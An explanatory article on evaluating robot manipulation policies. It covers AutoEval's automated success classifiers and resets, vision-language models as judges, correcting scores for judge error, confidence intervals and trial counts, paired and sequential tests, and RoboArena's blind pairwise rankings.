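Human evaluation is slow. One comparison of OpenVLA with other policies took more than 2,500 rollouts and over 100 hours of work. *AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that runs, judges and resets trials automatically. A researcher submits a policy over the internet, and a WidowX arm carries out its commands for 70 to 100 steps, depending on the task. A classifier then judges success from the final camera image, and a second policy resets the scene before the next trial.

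The system has three stations with five tasks: opening and closing a drawer, moving a plastic eggplant into a sink or into a basket, and folding a cloth.

To build the classifier for a station, someone steers the robot arm through scenes with the task finished and unfinished, which takes less than ten minutes and yields about 1,000 images. The researchers label the images by hand and use them to fine-tune PaliGemma, a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model, to answer a single question, such as whether the drawer is open. They use the classifier only if it is right on more than 95% of test images. Otherwise, they collect images it got wrong and train it again.

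The reset policy learns from 50 to 100 demonstrations of putting the scene back after both successful and failed trials. It is usually a fine-tuned version of OpenVLA, though a fixed script is enough for some drawer resets. Another classifier checks whether the reset worked, and the system tries again if it didn't.

Software catches most other faults. It limits the arm's reach and the effort of its joints, restarts motors that cut out, and repeats the affected trial. Tape keeps the drawer and the cloth on the table. If repeated resets or restarts fail, for example because the eggplant has fallen out of reach, the system messages a person on call.

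In a 24-hour AutoEval run of about 850 trials, a person had to step in three times. Zhou and colleagues estimate that the run took three minutes of a person's time, compared with about 16 hours for the same trials by hand, a reduction of more than 99%. The estimate leaves out the one to three hours of work needed to set up each new task, so AutoEval saves the most time on tasks that many policies will repeat. In an 11-hour test of one policy, the measured success rate began to fall after about eight hours because the motors had overheated, so AutoEval now pauses for 20 minutes every six hours.

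### AutoEval's agreement with people

Zhou and colleagues compared AutoEval with human evaluation for six policies, with 50 trials per policy on each task. The table shows the total successes across all six policies.

| Task | AutoEval, out of 300 | People, out of 300 | Largest difference for one policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | 104 | 98 | 29 against 24 |
| Close the drawer | 165 | 153 | 18 against 13 |
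| Eggplant to basket | 46 | 46 | None |
| Eggplant to sink | 47 | 47 | None |
| Fold the cloth | 46 | 35 | 12 against 3 |

The two sets of scores have an average Pearson correlation of 0.942, where 1 would be a perfect positive linear relationship. Their mean maximum rank violation, which measures ranking errors, is 0.015 (0 would be perfect). SimplerEnv's simulated scores matched human evaluation less closely.

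These averages partly reflect how far apart the policies' success rates are. On the drawer tasks, some policies almost always succeed and others almost never do, so even a mediocre judge would rank them roughly correctly. The cloth task is harder to judge. AutoEval counted 12 successes for Open π₀, an open reproduction of π₀, which put it second of six policies, while people counted three, which put it fourth.

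The eggplant results look odd because the human and AutoEval counts match exactly in all 12 cases, including 7, 38 and 47 successes out of 50. When Zhou and colleagues repeated six AutoEval tests after two months, the new counts were all close to the originals, but none matched exactly. They describe the comparison as human-run, but for the eggplant tasks people may have labelled AutoEval's own trials instead of running new ones. In that case, the match is good evidence that the classifier judges success correctly, but weak evidence that automatic resets give the same results as manual ones.

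Zhou and colleagues also examined 50 trials of the sink task and found three errors. In each, the reset policy had failed to restore the scene, so AutoEval recorded a success that hadn't happened.

### What one question about one image leaves out

AutoEval's classifier checks for one fixed outcome in one fixed scene. A new instruction such as "put the eggplant behind the basket" would need new images, new labels and probably a new reset policy.

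The classifier judges only the last image, so it would correctly fail a robot that put the eggplant in the basket and took it out again. Like any check of the final scene, it can't detect whether the robot took a forbidden route. The image might show a mug knocked over beside the basket, but the classifier wasn't trained to report it. The success rate also leaves out some of the worst collisions, because when the arm hits something hard enough to make a motor fail, AutoEval repeats the trial and scores only the repeat. Its report does list motor resets, so a careful reader could still notice a policy that causes such collisions.

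The scores are also weak evidence that a policy follows instructions. A drawer that starts open can only be closed, so a policy could pass without using the request. Open π₀ put the eggplant in the sink 47 times out of 50 but in the basket only 7 times, while another policy, MiniVLA, never put it in the sink but put it in the basket 38 times. A tendency to move things in one direction could explain these results, as could difficulty with one of the two grasps. A record of what the robot did in the failed trials would help distinguish these explanations.

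### General vision-language models as judges

A general vision-language model can, in principle, judge attempts at any instruction without new training. *FailBench* tests how well this works on 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources, 12 of which used real robots. Each of 13 models received the instruction and a recording, and judged whether the robot had succeeded. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77.

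Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of true successes that the judge accepts and the share of true failures that it rejects. A judge that always gives the same answer scores 0.5, however many failures the test contains. Ordinary accuracy can be misleading when one outcome is much more common than the other. RoboFAC-7B, a model trained to detect robot failures, has a published accuracy of 80.6% on a test where about 80% of the attempts were failures. On a balanced sample from the same source, it correctly labeled all 30 failures but also labeled 28 of the 30 successes as failures. Its balanced accuracy on that sample is (30/30 + 2/30) / 2 = 0.53.

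All five models trained specifically to detect robot failures did worse than the general models they were built on, though for two of them the difference was tiny. One of the five comes from *I-FailSense* (2025), which trained a model to detect when a robot's behaviour doesn't match the instruction. It was right 90% of the time on its own CALVIN data but no better than chance on average in *FailBench*. A judge's high accuracy on the data it was developed with is therefore weak evidence that it will work in another laboratory.

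Scores depended heavily on the kind of visual evidence available. Three of the general models scored at least 0.90 on household-style tasks from one source, but none of the 13 exceeded 0.60 on assembly tasks, where a peg can look seated when it is slightly out. An informal look at the errors of one model, Gemma-4-31B, suggests that such judges mostly detect when a robot picks the wrong object but mostly miss a grasp that slips or closes on nothing. In one case, a robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, and the model reported that the apple was in the bowl, which was empty. If this pattern holds generally, such judges are better suited to detecting off-task behaviour than unfinished work.

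Cropping the picture to the region that shows the outcome raised Gemini's average by 2.3 points. Changing the judge's instructions can reduce one kind of error but increase another. In *When the World Is the Test Suite*, a revised prompt lowered false acceptances from 26.1% to 0% on a set of demonstration clips, but the judge then recognised only 68.8% of the successes.

Newer models do better, at least in simulation. In *PROVE* (Lyu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6.1 Sol judged rollouts from RoboCasa365 and agreed with people 86.12% of the time, compared with 69.09% for the benchmark's own success code. The paper's system, also called PROVE, reached 96.83% by separating the success criteria from the evidence. A model first writes down what success requires, using the instruction, the starting scene and a generated picture of the goal. It then checks those conditions against actual camera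 frames from the end of the rollout, without access to the generated picture. When PROVE and the benchmark's code disagreed, reviewers in a blind test sided with PROVE in 95.42% of cases. Like AutoEval's classifier, however, PROVE checks only the end of the rollout. Its agreement rate is not directly comparable with the balanced accuracies in *FailBench*.

### How a judge with 0.77 balanced accuracy distorts scores

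A judge with a balanced accuracy of 0.77 could be lenient, strict or anything in between. The table shows three hypothetical sets of error rates that each give this balanced accuracy, applied to a policy that truly succeeds 90% of the time and to one that succeeds 50% of the time.

| Assumed judge | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | Score of the 90% policy | Score of the 50% policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
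| Even | 77% | 23% | 71.6% | 50.0% |
| Lenient | 92% | 38% | 86.6% | 65.0% |
| Strict | 62% | 8% | 56.6% | 35.0% |

The lenient judge's first score is 0.9 × 92 + 0.1 × 38 = 86.6. This judge barely changes the good policy's score but adds 15 points to the weaker one's, while the even judge does roughly the reverse. In all three cases, the 40-point gap between the policies shrinks to 21.6 points.

If a is again the share of failures accepted and b the share of successes rejected, every true difference is multiplied by 1 − a − b, which equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1. A balanced accuracy of 0.77 gives a factor of 0.54. If a judge made 5% errors of each kind, the factor would be 0.90, and the gap would shrink only to 36 points.

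As long as a and b are the same for both policies, the better one still has the higher expected score. But a smaller gap is harder to distinguish from random variation, and a judge that makes more mistakes on one policy than the other could reverse their ranking.

### Which sensors reveal a false success

Some judging errors happen because the recording doesn't show whether the task succeeded. Bedi (2026), in *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, tested which sensors reveal failures that a robot has logged as successes. (These silent failures are what Song and colleagues call phantom successes.) In simulation, a two-armed robot either passed a cube from one arm to the other or inserted a peg. Bedi varied the objects' positions and friction so that some attempts went wrong naturally, and kept 500 attempts per task that a crude check based on the robot's joints had accepted as successful.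 Of these, 47.6% of the cube attempts and 31.8% of the peg attempts had actually failed.

Bedi then trained one detector on the movements of the arm joints and another on the final camera image. These are the shares of the false successes that each one caught:

| Task | Joint movements | Camera image |
|---|---|---|
| Passing the cube | 97% | 99% |
| Inserting the peg | 65% | 94% |

The joint detector also rejected about 19% of the true successes on the peg task. Even its better results overstate how well it would work on a real robot, because they depend on speed differences of about one part in a thousand, which real sensor noise would hide. The camera detector's task was also easy, because it only had to locate a coloured object in a clean simulated image.

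Still, the peg result suggests that a camera can add information that joint movements don't provide. This is consistent with the poor assembly results in *FailBench*, because Bedi trained a separate detector for each task, while the general models had to judge real recordings of unfamiliar parts. For a fixed task, a small specialised judge like AutoEval's may well be the better choice. A force sensor might help when success depends on contact, although Bedi's force-based detector did no measurably better than the one that used joint movements.

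### Correcting a score for the judge's errors

Readers can correct for a judge's errors if they know its two error rates, but papers seldom report them. Wan and colleagues, who surveyed about 150 ways of checking robot behaviour, found that papers usually report how well an automated judge agrees with human labels, but far less often report the error rate of the labels themselves. A single agreement rate also doesn't show whether the judge is lenient or strict. Zhou and colleagues, for example, give the overall accuracy of AutoEval's classifiers but not the two error rates.

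The correction itself takes four steps:

1. Draw a random sample of the policy's rollouts on each task. Have people label them using written criteria and without seeing the judge's verdicts. Two people should label some of the same rollouts to show how often they agree.
2. Use these labels to calculate the judge's two error rates, a and b.
3. If r is the success rate according to the judge, calculate the corrected rate (r − a) / (1 − a − b).
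4. Repeat the labelling for each new policy.

Suppose the judge accepts 65% of a policy's 500 rollouts. People label 100 of the rollouts and find 50 successes and 50 failures. The judge accepted 46 of the successes and 19 of the failures, so a is 19/50, or 38%, and b is 4/50, or 8%. The corrected success rate is (65 − 38) / (100 − 38 − 8), or 50%.

The result is uncertain because, with only 50 labelled failures, the true value of a could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 52%. Dividing by 0.54 also nearly doubles any error in r. The formula becomes unreliable as a judge's accuracy approaches chance, because the denominator approaches zero.

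Error rates measured on one task may not apply to another. *Keep or Roll Back?* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a fairly small vision-language model, against a simulator's success check. Overall, the model accepted 82% of successes and 24% of failures. But the difference between these two rates, which is the denominator of the correction, was 0.47, 0.36 and 0.94 on the three tasks, so a single correction for all three would have been wrong for each.

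Policies also differ in how hard their failures are to detect. *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (2026) describes a robot that had to put an object in a tray but sometimes left it hovering above the bottom. Further training made hovering rarer, but the remaining hovers were mostly below the tray's rim, where the gap was hard to see on camera. *When the World Is the Test Suite* reports that the share of such hovers accepted by a fixed judge rose from 31.1% to 50.0%.

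In the worked example, a similar change would make the old correction misleading. If a new policy also succeeds 50% of the time but the judge accepts 50% of its failures instead of 38%, its measured rate is 71%. Correcting with the old error rates gives 61%, so the new policy wrongly appears to be 11 points better.

For simple tasks, it may be easier to label every trial by hand. Zhou and colleagues report that a person can check the results of 50 AutoEval trials in one or two minutes, so 500 would take 10 to 20 minutes. AutoEval saves people time mostly because nobody has to watch and reset the robot, and a laboratory can keep that benefit while people still make the final judgment.

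## Choosing the number of trials and reporting uncertainty

Even when every trial is judged correctly, a success rate from a few trials can be far from the policy's true rate, the share it would complete over unlimited trials in the same conditions. In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) put the usual number of real-robot trials at 10 to 60 per policy and setting. That is enough to distinguish a good policy from a very poor one, but often too few to distinguish between two good ones.

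### The interval around a success rate

A 95% confidence interval is a range of true rates that fit the observed result reasonably well. If researchers repeated the whole evaluation many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. For a success rate p from n trials, Wilson's formula gives the two ends as

[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

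For 8 successes in 10 trials, the interval is (0.8 + 0.192 ± 0.314) / 1.384, or about 49% to 94%. For 45 successes in 50, it is (0.9 + 0.038 ± 0.092) / 1.077, or about 79% to 96%. The next table shows how slowly the interval narrows as trials are added when the policy succeeds in 90% of them.

| Successes | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 60% to 98% |
| 45 of 50 | 79% to 96% |
| 90 of 100 | 83% to 94% |
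| 450 of 500 | 87% to 92% |

Halving the width takes roughly four times as many trials.

A simpler formula for the 95% confidence interval is p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed success rate and n is the number of trials. It works well for large samples but badly for small ones. With 9 successes in 10 trials, it gives 71% to 109%. Yang, Dagli and colleagues ran each RoboLab task 10 times per policy and report margins of error of about 30 points near a 50% success rate and 19 points near 90%. They recommend at least 100 episodes per task for drawing conclusions about single tasks or about differences under 10 points.

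Both formulas assume that the trials are independent. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns that robot trials can be correlated because they share a setup, an operator or a continuous run. If a robot's motors overheat, as AutoEval's did, a hundred trials from one hot afternoon would provide less information about the policy than either formula implies.

The interval also doesn't cover choices made after seeing the results. *SuperSuit* (2026) tested three saved versions of each policy, 20 times per task, and reported the best one. One such result, 17 of 20, has an interval of 64% to 95%. The paper notes that this interval doesn't account for the upward bias from picking the best of three.

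### Separating 80% from 90%

Suppose one policy succeeds in 40 of 50 trials and another in 45 of 50. A standard method for combining two Wilson intervals puts the difference in their success rates between −4 and +24 percentage points, so the second policy could be much better or slightly worse.

To plan a comparison, researchers usually accept a 5% risk of announcing a difference when there is none, and ask for an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The number of trials for each policy is then about

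n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

Detecting a difference between policies with true success rates of 80% and 90%, using a two-sided 5% test with 80% power, requires 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.09) / 0.01, or about 196 trials per policy and 392 in total. Separating 80% from 85% would require about 900 per policy.

Testing the difference between two success rates is much better than checking whether their separate intervals overlap. If two policies succeed in 120 and 135 of 150 trials each, their intervals are 73% to 86% and 84% to 94%, which overlap. But the interval for the difference is 2 to 18 percentage points, which is fairly good evidence that the second policy is better.

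### Paired trials

Researchers can often manage with fewer trials by running both policies from the same starting scenes. Some scenes are easy for both policies and some are hard for both, and these say nothing about which is better. Only the scenes where one succeeds and the other fails do. Here is an invented result for 100 starting scenes:

| | New policy succeeds | New policy fails |
|---|---|---|
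| Old policy succeeds | 78 | 2 |
| Old policy fails | 12 | 8 |

The old policy scores 80% and the new one 90%, but their outcomes differ in only 14 scenes. The new policy alone succeeds in 12 of these, and the old policy alone in 2. McNemar's test, the usual test for paired successes and failures, gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if each difference were equally likely to favor either policy. Here that probability is about 1.3%.

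The number of scenes needed is about 7.85 × (D − d²) / d², where D is the share of scenes in which one policy succeeds and the other fails, and d is the difference between their success rates. With D at 14% and d at 10 points, that is 102 scenes, or 204 rollouts instead of the 392 needed without pairing. If the starting scene made no difference to either policy's chances, D would be 26% and the formula would give 196 scenes, or 392 rollouts, so pairing would save nothing. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), another survey, gives 57 pairs for a 20-point difference.

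*Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026) used this design to measure what each part of a robot system contributed, with 20 simulated tasks and five matched starting states for each. The full system beat the baseline by 28 points, and 100 pairs are easily enough to establish a difference that large. Several parts had smaller effects with wide intervals, and the paper treats these results only as supporting evidence.

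In simulation, pairing is easiest when both policies run on the same machine. Jiang, Tan and colleagues reran LIBERO tasks with the same policy, seed and starting state but a different processor. The simulations diverged in all ten tasks, and in five the differences affected the camera images and the robot's actions. Policies run on different processors still share a starting scene, but the pairs match less exactly.

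### What an average over tasks hides

Pooling tasks gives a narrower interval because it includes more rollouts. An 80% average over ten tasks could mean that the robot succeeds 80% of the time on each, or that it always succeeds on eight and never on the other two. Someone who needs one of those two tasks couldn't tell from the average that the robot fails at it.

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Toyota Research Institute, 2025) compared policies trained from scratch on one task with large behavior models, its name for policies trained on many tasks. The large behavior models were pretrained on about 1,700 hours of varied robot data and then fine-tuned. Averaged over 16 familiar simulated tasks, the fine-tuned policies were significantly better. On individual tasks, they were significantly better on only three and significantly worse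 on one, turning a cup upside down. On that task, the fine-tuned policy succeeded 33.5% of the time, and the robot never left its starting pose in 89 of 200 rollouts.

When the team changed the lighting, textures and other details, the number of tasks with a significant advantage rose from three to ten. The average had the right sign in both conditions, but a developer would also want to see the result for the cup.

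### A protocol for real robots

Much of this practice goes back to Kress-Gazit and colleagues. They recommend writing down success criteria, matching starting scenes, alternating the policies within one session without telling the evaluator which is running, and reporting counts as well as percentages. In their pancake task, two policies succeeded in 15 of 18 and 11 of 17 trials. Assuming beforehand that all true success rates were equally likely, they calculated an 11% probability that the second policy was actually better. With ten times as many trials and the same percentages, that probability fell almost to zero. A reader who saw only the percentages, 83% and 65%, couldn't tell these two cases apart.

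A comparison that doesn't find a winner can still show how the policies differ. In another test, one policy put an energy bar on a tray in 13 of 20 trials and a second did so in 14. When the first policy failed, it was usually because it couldn't grasp or hold the bar. The second picked the bar up every time but sometimes didn't put it on the tray.

The Toyota team applied these ideas on a much larger scale. It ran 50 real rollouts per task, policy and condition, and usually 200 in simulation, for a total of 1,800 real rollouts and more than 47,000 simulated ones. On the real robots, operators used an image overlay to match each starting scene, as RoboChallenge's testers do. They ran every policy once from that scene, in random order and without being told which was which, before moving to the next scene. They also answered yes-or-no questions about each attempt.

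Other people later rechecked about 27% of nearly 2,700 rollouts and disagreed with the recorded success in 2.31% of them. When comparing more than two policies, the team also lowered the significance threshold for each test, because each additional comparison raises the chance of a false finding.

Even so, the team says its real-robot results may miss small effects and warns of a "significant risk that many robotics papers are measuring statistical noise". Fifty trials per task is a sensible number for finding large differences, but by the formula above, an unpaired comparison of 80% and 90% success rates needs about four times as many.

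### Stopping a comparison early

If an evaluator runs 20 trials, checks the result, and adds 20 more when the difference isn't yet significant, the risk of a false finding with an ordinary test rises above 5%, because each check is another chance for random variation to produce a significant result. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues developed a test called STEP that allows repeated checks, as long as the evaluator sets a maximum number of trials in advance.

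On a towel-folding task, two versions of a policy succeeded in 56% and 92% of 50 trials each. STEP would have detected the difference after 19 to 23 trials per version, depending on the maximum number of trials allowed. On a carrot-and-plate task, OpenVLA succeeded in 76% of 100 trials and an older policy, Octo, in 68%. The test reached no decision, which doesn't mean the two are equally good. If those were the true rates, the comparison would need a maximum of about 500 trials per policy.

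A newer method also works with partial credit. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, keep a running measure of evidence, X, that starts at 1. After each pair of trials, they update it by

X ← X × [1 + ξ(r_new − r_old)],

where r_new and r_old are the two policies' scores between 0 and 1. The number ξ, also between 0 and 1, sets how strongly one pair counts, and the method chooses it using earlier trials only. The comparison stops in favour of the new policy when X reaches 20. If the new policy is no better, X doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20.

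For example, with ξ fixed at 0.5, a pair in which only the new policy succeeds multiplies X by 1.5, and a pair in which only the old policy succeeds halves it. Eight wins and no losses bring X to 25.6, which is enough. With one loss, the new policy needs ten wins.

Snyder, Badithela and colleagues tested several such methods on Toyota's data from five difficult real-robot tasks, with up to 500 rollouts in total. When the methods used only success and failure, early stopping saved 16% to 25% of the rollouts and left three of the five tasks undecided. When they used partial credit, it saved about 45% and left one undecided. But partial-credit scores can rank policies differently from success rates.

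### Which published gains must be real

Most simulation papers publish only averages, so readers can't run a paired test. In June 2026, Jiang, Tan and colleagues worked out what readers can conclude from the averages alone. For each claim to have beaten the previous best score, they considered every set of individual outcomes that could produce the two published averages. The gain is significant if all of these sets pass a paired test at the 5% level, not significant if none do, and undecided if only some do.

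Take a LIBERO suite with ten tasks and 50 rollouts per task, and a previous best of 96%, or 480 successes. Applying their formulas gives these limits:

| New score | Extra successes | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 96.2% or 96.4% | 1 or 2 | Cannot be significant |
| 96.6% to 97.8% | 3 to 9 | Undecided |
| 98.0% or more | 10 or more | Must be significant |

The middle group is undecided because significance depends on which rollouts each policy failed. A new score of 97%, for example, would be a significant improvement if the new policy succeeded in five rollouts where the old one failed and matched it everywhere else, but not if it succeeded in all 20 rollouts where the old one failed and then failed in 15 others.

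The share of claimed gains that must be significant varies greatly between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Provably significant gains |
|---|---|
| LIBERO | 19.8% |
| SimplerEnv | 19.7% |
| RoboCasa | 53.3% |
| RoboTwin 2.0 | 73.7% |

The roughly 80% of gains on LIBERO that were not shown to be significant may still include real ones. Many are undecided, and individual outcomes might show that they are significant. Even a gain that isn't significant can be real but too small for the test to detect. The higher shares of significant gains on RoboCasa and RoboTwin 2.0 are also partly due to fewer papers reporting results on them, which leaves the scores further apart.

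A statistically significant gain may not be real. Jiang, Tan and colleagues counted 79 papers with LIBERO results in March 2026. If 79 new policies were all exactly as good as the previous best, about four would still pass a test at the 5% level.

Their remedy, which takes little effort, is for benchmarks to require authors to publish the result of every rollout. Anyone could then run the paired test, which can detect much smaller gains than a comparison of averages can.

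### Errors that more trials do not reduce

More trials reduce random error, but they don't correct a faulty success check. In the earlier example, a lenient judge turns a true success rate of 50% into an expected score of 65%. With 13 recorded successes in 20 trials, the interval is 43% to 82%, which includes the true rate. With 650 in 1,000, the interval is 62% to 68%, which excludes the true rate even though the larger evaluation looks more trustworthy.

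Extra trials of one trained policy also do not measure how much the result would change if its developers trained it again. The Toyota team left this variation out of its intervals because measuring it would be very expensive. A significant difference between two trained policies is therefore weaker evidence about the methods that produced them than about the policies themselves.

With a fixed budget, it can make sense to run fewer trials and use the time saved to check the verdicts. If a judge might be inflating a score by 15 points, labelling 100 rollouts by hand will usually be more useful than running another 500.

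## Ranking policies by blind pairwise trials in many laboratories

One laboratory can run two policies from the same starting scene, but a second laboratory can rarely reproduce that scene because its lighting, camera angles and table differ slightly. RoboArena, a network that began in June 2025 with seven universities, therefore matches conditions only within each comparison. Two policies attempt the same task in the same scene, and a person decides which did better. The next comparison can be a different task on another continent. Combining many such comparisons gives a ranking of the policies, but not the share of instructions that each one carried out.

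### One comparison from start to finish

All the laboratories use the same robot setup, called DROID. It has a Franka Panda arm on a movable table, a camera on the wrist and at least one more beside the arm. The policies run on remote servers and send their commands over the internet, so a company can enter a policy without handing over the model. As *RoboArena* describes it, a comparison has five steps:

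1. An evaluator asks a central server for two policies. The server draws them at random and gives the evaluator only their network addresses.
2. The evaluator arranges any scene and writes any instruction that seems suitable.
3. The evaluator runs the first policy until it completes the task or time runs out, restores the scene as closely as possible, and runs the second.
4. The evaluator gives each rollout a progress score from 0 to 100, chooses the better policy, and writes down the reason.
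5. The server stores the instruction, the feedback and the recordings, and uses them to update the ranking.

The progress score reflects the furthest point the robot reached. Evaluators estimate it without a shared rubric because each invents their own task. They also decide for themselves what makes one policy preferable to the other.

A faulty policy could damage someone else's robot, so a specially trained evaluator first tries each new one in a test environment, ready to intervene. RoboArena keeps the network supplied with evaluators by giving them one credit for each comparison they run. They can exchange each credit for one comparison between their own policy and another from the pool. A team that runs 100 comparisons therefore gets 100 back, in far more varied scenes than it could set up itself. Several institutions donate credits to teams that have no robot.

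### From preferences to a ranking

The usual way to turn such preferences into a ranking is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each policy a single number θ for its ability. The probability that policy A beats policy B is

p(A beats B) = σ(θ_A − θ_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two policies of equal ability each have a 50% chance of winning a comparison, and a policy whose ability is higher by 1 has a 73% chance. A program finds the abilities that make the recorded results most probable. Two policies don't have to be compared directly, because their results against other policies connect them. Elo ratings, known from chess, use the same formula but adjust the two policies' ratings after each comparison instead of fitting all the results together.

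The Bradley-Terry model assumes that every comparison takes place under the same conditions. In RoboArena, the tasks vary a great deal. A task that neither policy can do is uninformative, and a policy that is good at folding cloth may be bad at opening drawers. RoboArena's developers therefore assume that each comparison belongs to one of T hidden groups of tasks:

p(A beats B) = Σₜ νₜ × σ(θ_A + ψ_A,t − τₜ) × [1 − σ(θ_B + ψ_B,t − τₜ)].

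The symbols have these meanings:

- νₜ is the share of comparisons that belong to group t. The shares add up to 1.
- θ_A and θ_B are the overall abilities of the two policies.
- ψ_A,t is how much better or worse A is at the tasks in group t than its overall ability suggests, and ψ_B,t is the same for B.
- τₜ is the difficulty of group t.

The first σ is the probability that A solves a task from group t, and the second is the probability that B does. A wins if it solves the task and B doesn't.

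Suppose there is only one group, with a difficulty of 0 and no special strengths or weaknesses, and that A has an ability of 1 and B an ability of 0. Then A solves the task with probability σ(1) = 0.73 and B with probability σ(0) = 0.50. The probability that only A solves it is 0.73 × 0.50 = 0.37, and the probability that only B does is 0.27 × 0.50 = 0.13. The remaining 0.50 is undecided, because both succeed or both fail. Among the decided trials, A wins 0.37 / 0.50, or about 73%, the same as in the Bradley-Terry model.

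On a much harder task, with a difficulty of 4, about 94% of trials are undecided, but A still wins 73% of the rest. Difficulty cancels out of the ratio of A's wins to B's, so it affects only how often a trial is decided. Only the ψ terms can change A's share of the decided trials.

Evaluators can also record a tie. If q_A and q_B are the two probabilities of solving the task, the probability of a tie is

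2ν_tie × √(q_A(1 − q_A) q_B(1 − q_B)),

where ν_tie is a number between 0 and 1. In the example, this is at most 0.44, not the full 0.50, so the probabilities of a win, a loss and a tie don't add up to 1. One consequence is that, with a single group, the best-fitting abilities depend only on each policy's own share of wins, counting a tie as half a win. The strength of its opponents drops out. Random draws even out the opponents over time, so this probably did little harm in the original study. It would matter more on a leaderboard where policies arrive at different times and face different rivals.

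The groups are hidden, meaning the program is not given the group each task belongs to. It alternates between estimating each comparison's group from the result and adjusting the other numbers to fit. With seven policies and the default of 60 groups, it estimates almost 550 numbers from 612 preferences, with penalties to keep the abilities and the ψ terms small. Interpreting one of these groups as "drawer tasks" or "cloth tasks" would be unwise.

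### Checking the ranking

The study tested seven policies, each made by training either π₀ or the vision-language model PaliGemma further on the DROID dataset. After each blind comparison, the evaluator also ran the other five policies on the same task and scored their progress, so the 612 comparisons produced 4,284 rollouts. Averaging each policy's progress scores across all its rollouts gave a reference ranking, with π₀-FAST-DROID, a version of π₀, at the top.

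The researchers checked how closely less demanding methods matched this reference. One was a standard evaluation from earlier work, with 17 fixed tasks and 44 rollouts per policy. The others used only the two policies in each blind comparison. Rank violation here means the mean maximum rank violation, in percentage points.

| Method | Pearson correlation | Rank violation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard evaluation with 17 tasks | 0.69 | 13 |
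| Preferences, Elo | 0.90 | 5.7 |
| Preferences, Bradley-Terry | 0.97 | 2.7 |
| Preferences, hidden task groups | 0.98 | 1.8 |
| Average progress scores | 0.98 | 1.1 |

The hidden groups improve only slightly on plain Bradley-Terry. The researchers also searched over settings such as the number of groups, and that search could account for a gain this small.

Random subsets of about 100 comparisons were enough to rank the policies well. That is about 200 rollouts, or 29 per policy, fewer than the standard evaluation used. Separating closely matched policies would take more comparisons.

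The reference ranking comes from the same sessions as the preferences, with the same people scoring the same tasks in the same scenes. The high correlations therefore show that a sample of blind preferences can recover the ranking that exhaustive scoring would have given, but not that this ranking is right about which policy follows instructions best. An evaluator who is lenient about a robot picking up the wrong object will probably be lenient in both the preference and the progress score.

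Average progress has a further advantage because the 1,224 scores it uses are among the 4,284 that make up the reference. The standard evaluation used different tasks, which partly explains its lower correlation. There were also only seven policies. If we treat them as a random sample, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.69 runs from about −0.13 to 0.95. A better test would have other people score new rollouts in new scenes.

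I would still trust 612 varied comparisons over 17 fixed tasks for choosing a general-purpose policy, but mostly because of the variety.

### Preferences and instruction adherence

Preferences and progress scores disagreed in 11% of comparisons. Either the evaluator preferred one policy although both had the same score, or the preference went against the scores. *RoboArena* prints some of the written reasons from pairs with equal scores:

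| What both robots did | Which one the evaluator preferred |
|---|---|
| Completed the task | The one that succeeded on the first try |
| Picked up a cup instead of pushing it | The one that then stopped, while the other kept grabbing the cup |
| Took an object out of a bowl | The one that put it down right next to the bowl |
| Closed a drawer most of the way | The one that went straight for the drawer, while plastic food distracted the other |

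Other evaluators preferred the faster or more decisive robot. These preferences are sensible, but most aren't about whether the robot followed the instruction. In the cup example, one robot won even though neither pushed the cup.

A human evaluator can notice things that a success check misses. The person who asked for a bowl on a plate "without passing over the mug" watches the whole rollout and can mark down a robot that passed over the mug or knocked it over. But the protocol doesn't require evaluators to do this, and if both robots knock over the mug, a preference between them can't show it. The progress score reflects the furthest point reached, so a robot that puts the bowl on the plate and then sweeps it off could still get 100.

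Evaluators also choose the scene freely. If the scene makes the task obvious, as in AutoEval's drawer tasks, a policy can win without using the instruction. Some evaluators wrote much more demanding requests, such as picking up a dish scrubber without touching the spoon. A policy's rating combines both kinds of task in whatever proportion the evaluators chose.

The recordings and written reasons are more informative about how well policies follow language than the ranking is. An appendix to the paper compares families of policies. Policies that produce movements one token at a time, as a language model produces text, did better at picking, stacking and sorting, which the researchers attribute to more precise language following. Policies that produce movements by gradually refining random noise were good at sliding and wiping, but often fell behind when the instruction was precise, for example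 about which object to knock over. In general, the policies struggled with instructions that depended on an object's colour or type, or that had several steps.

The paper also includes a long report on π₀-FAST-DROID, the strongest policy. The policy correctly put a blue cup in a yellow bowl and coped with a misspelled instruction. But when an evaluator told it to "do absolutely nothing", it moved anyway. When told to place a carrot and then fold a towel, it failed to fold the towel. In another trial, it was told to hit a robot, presumably a toy, with a marker, but it grasped the robot instead. Sometimes it carried the right object to the right place but didn't release it.

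A language model wrote this report from the evaluators' feedback, with links to the videos so that readers could check it. The researchers tested parts of the process. The model that sorted tasks into categories agreed with a human expert on 94.6% of 448 samples, and win rates supported most of the report's comparisons between policies. For example, π₀-FAST-DROID won more often than the other policies at sorting and less often at opening and closing things. The win-rate comparison didn't cover the remarks about instruction following, which are examples without counts. They can help researchers decide what to test next, but they don't show how often the policy ignores a request.

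### A high rank with a low success rate

Bradley-Terry abilities have no fixed zero, so adding 10 to every policy's ability doesn't change the predicted win rates. In the model with task groups, two policies whose abilities differ by 1 could solve 73% and 50% of tasks, or 2.7% and 1%. Neither policy in the second pair would be useful in a kitchen, but the better one would still win 73% of the decided trials.

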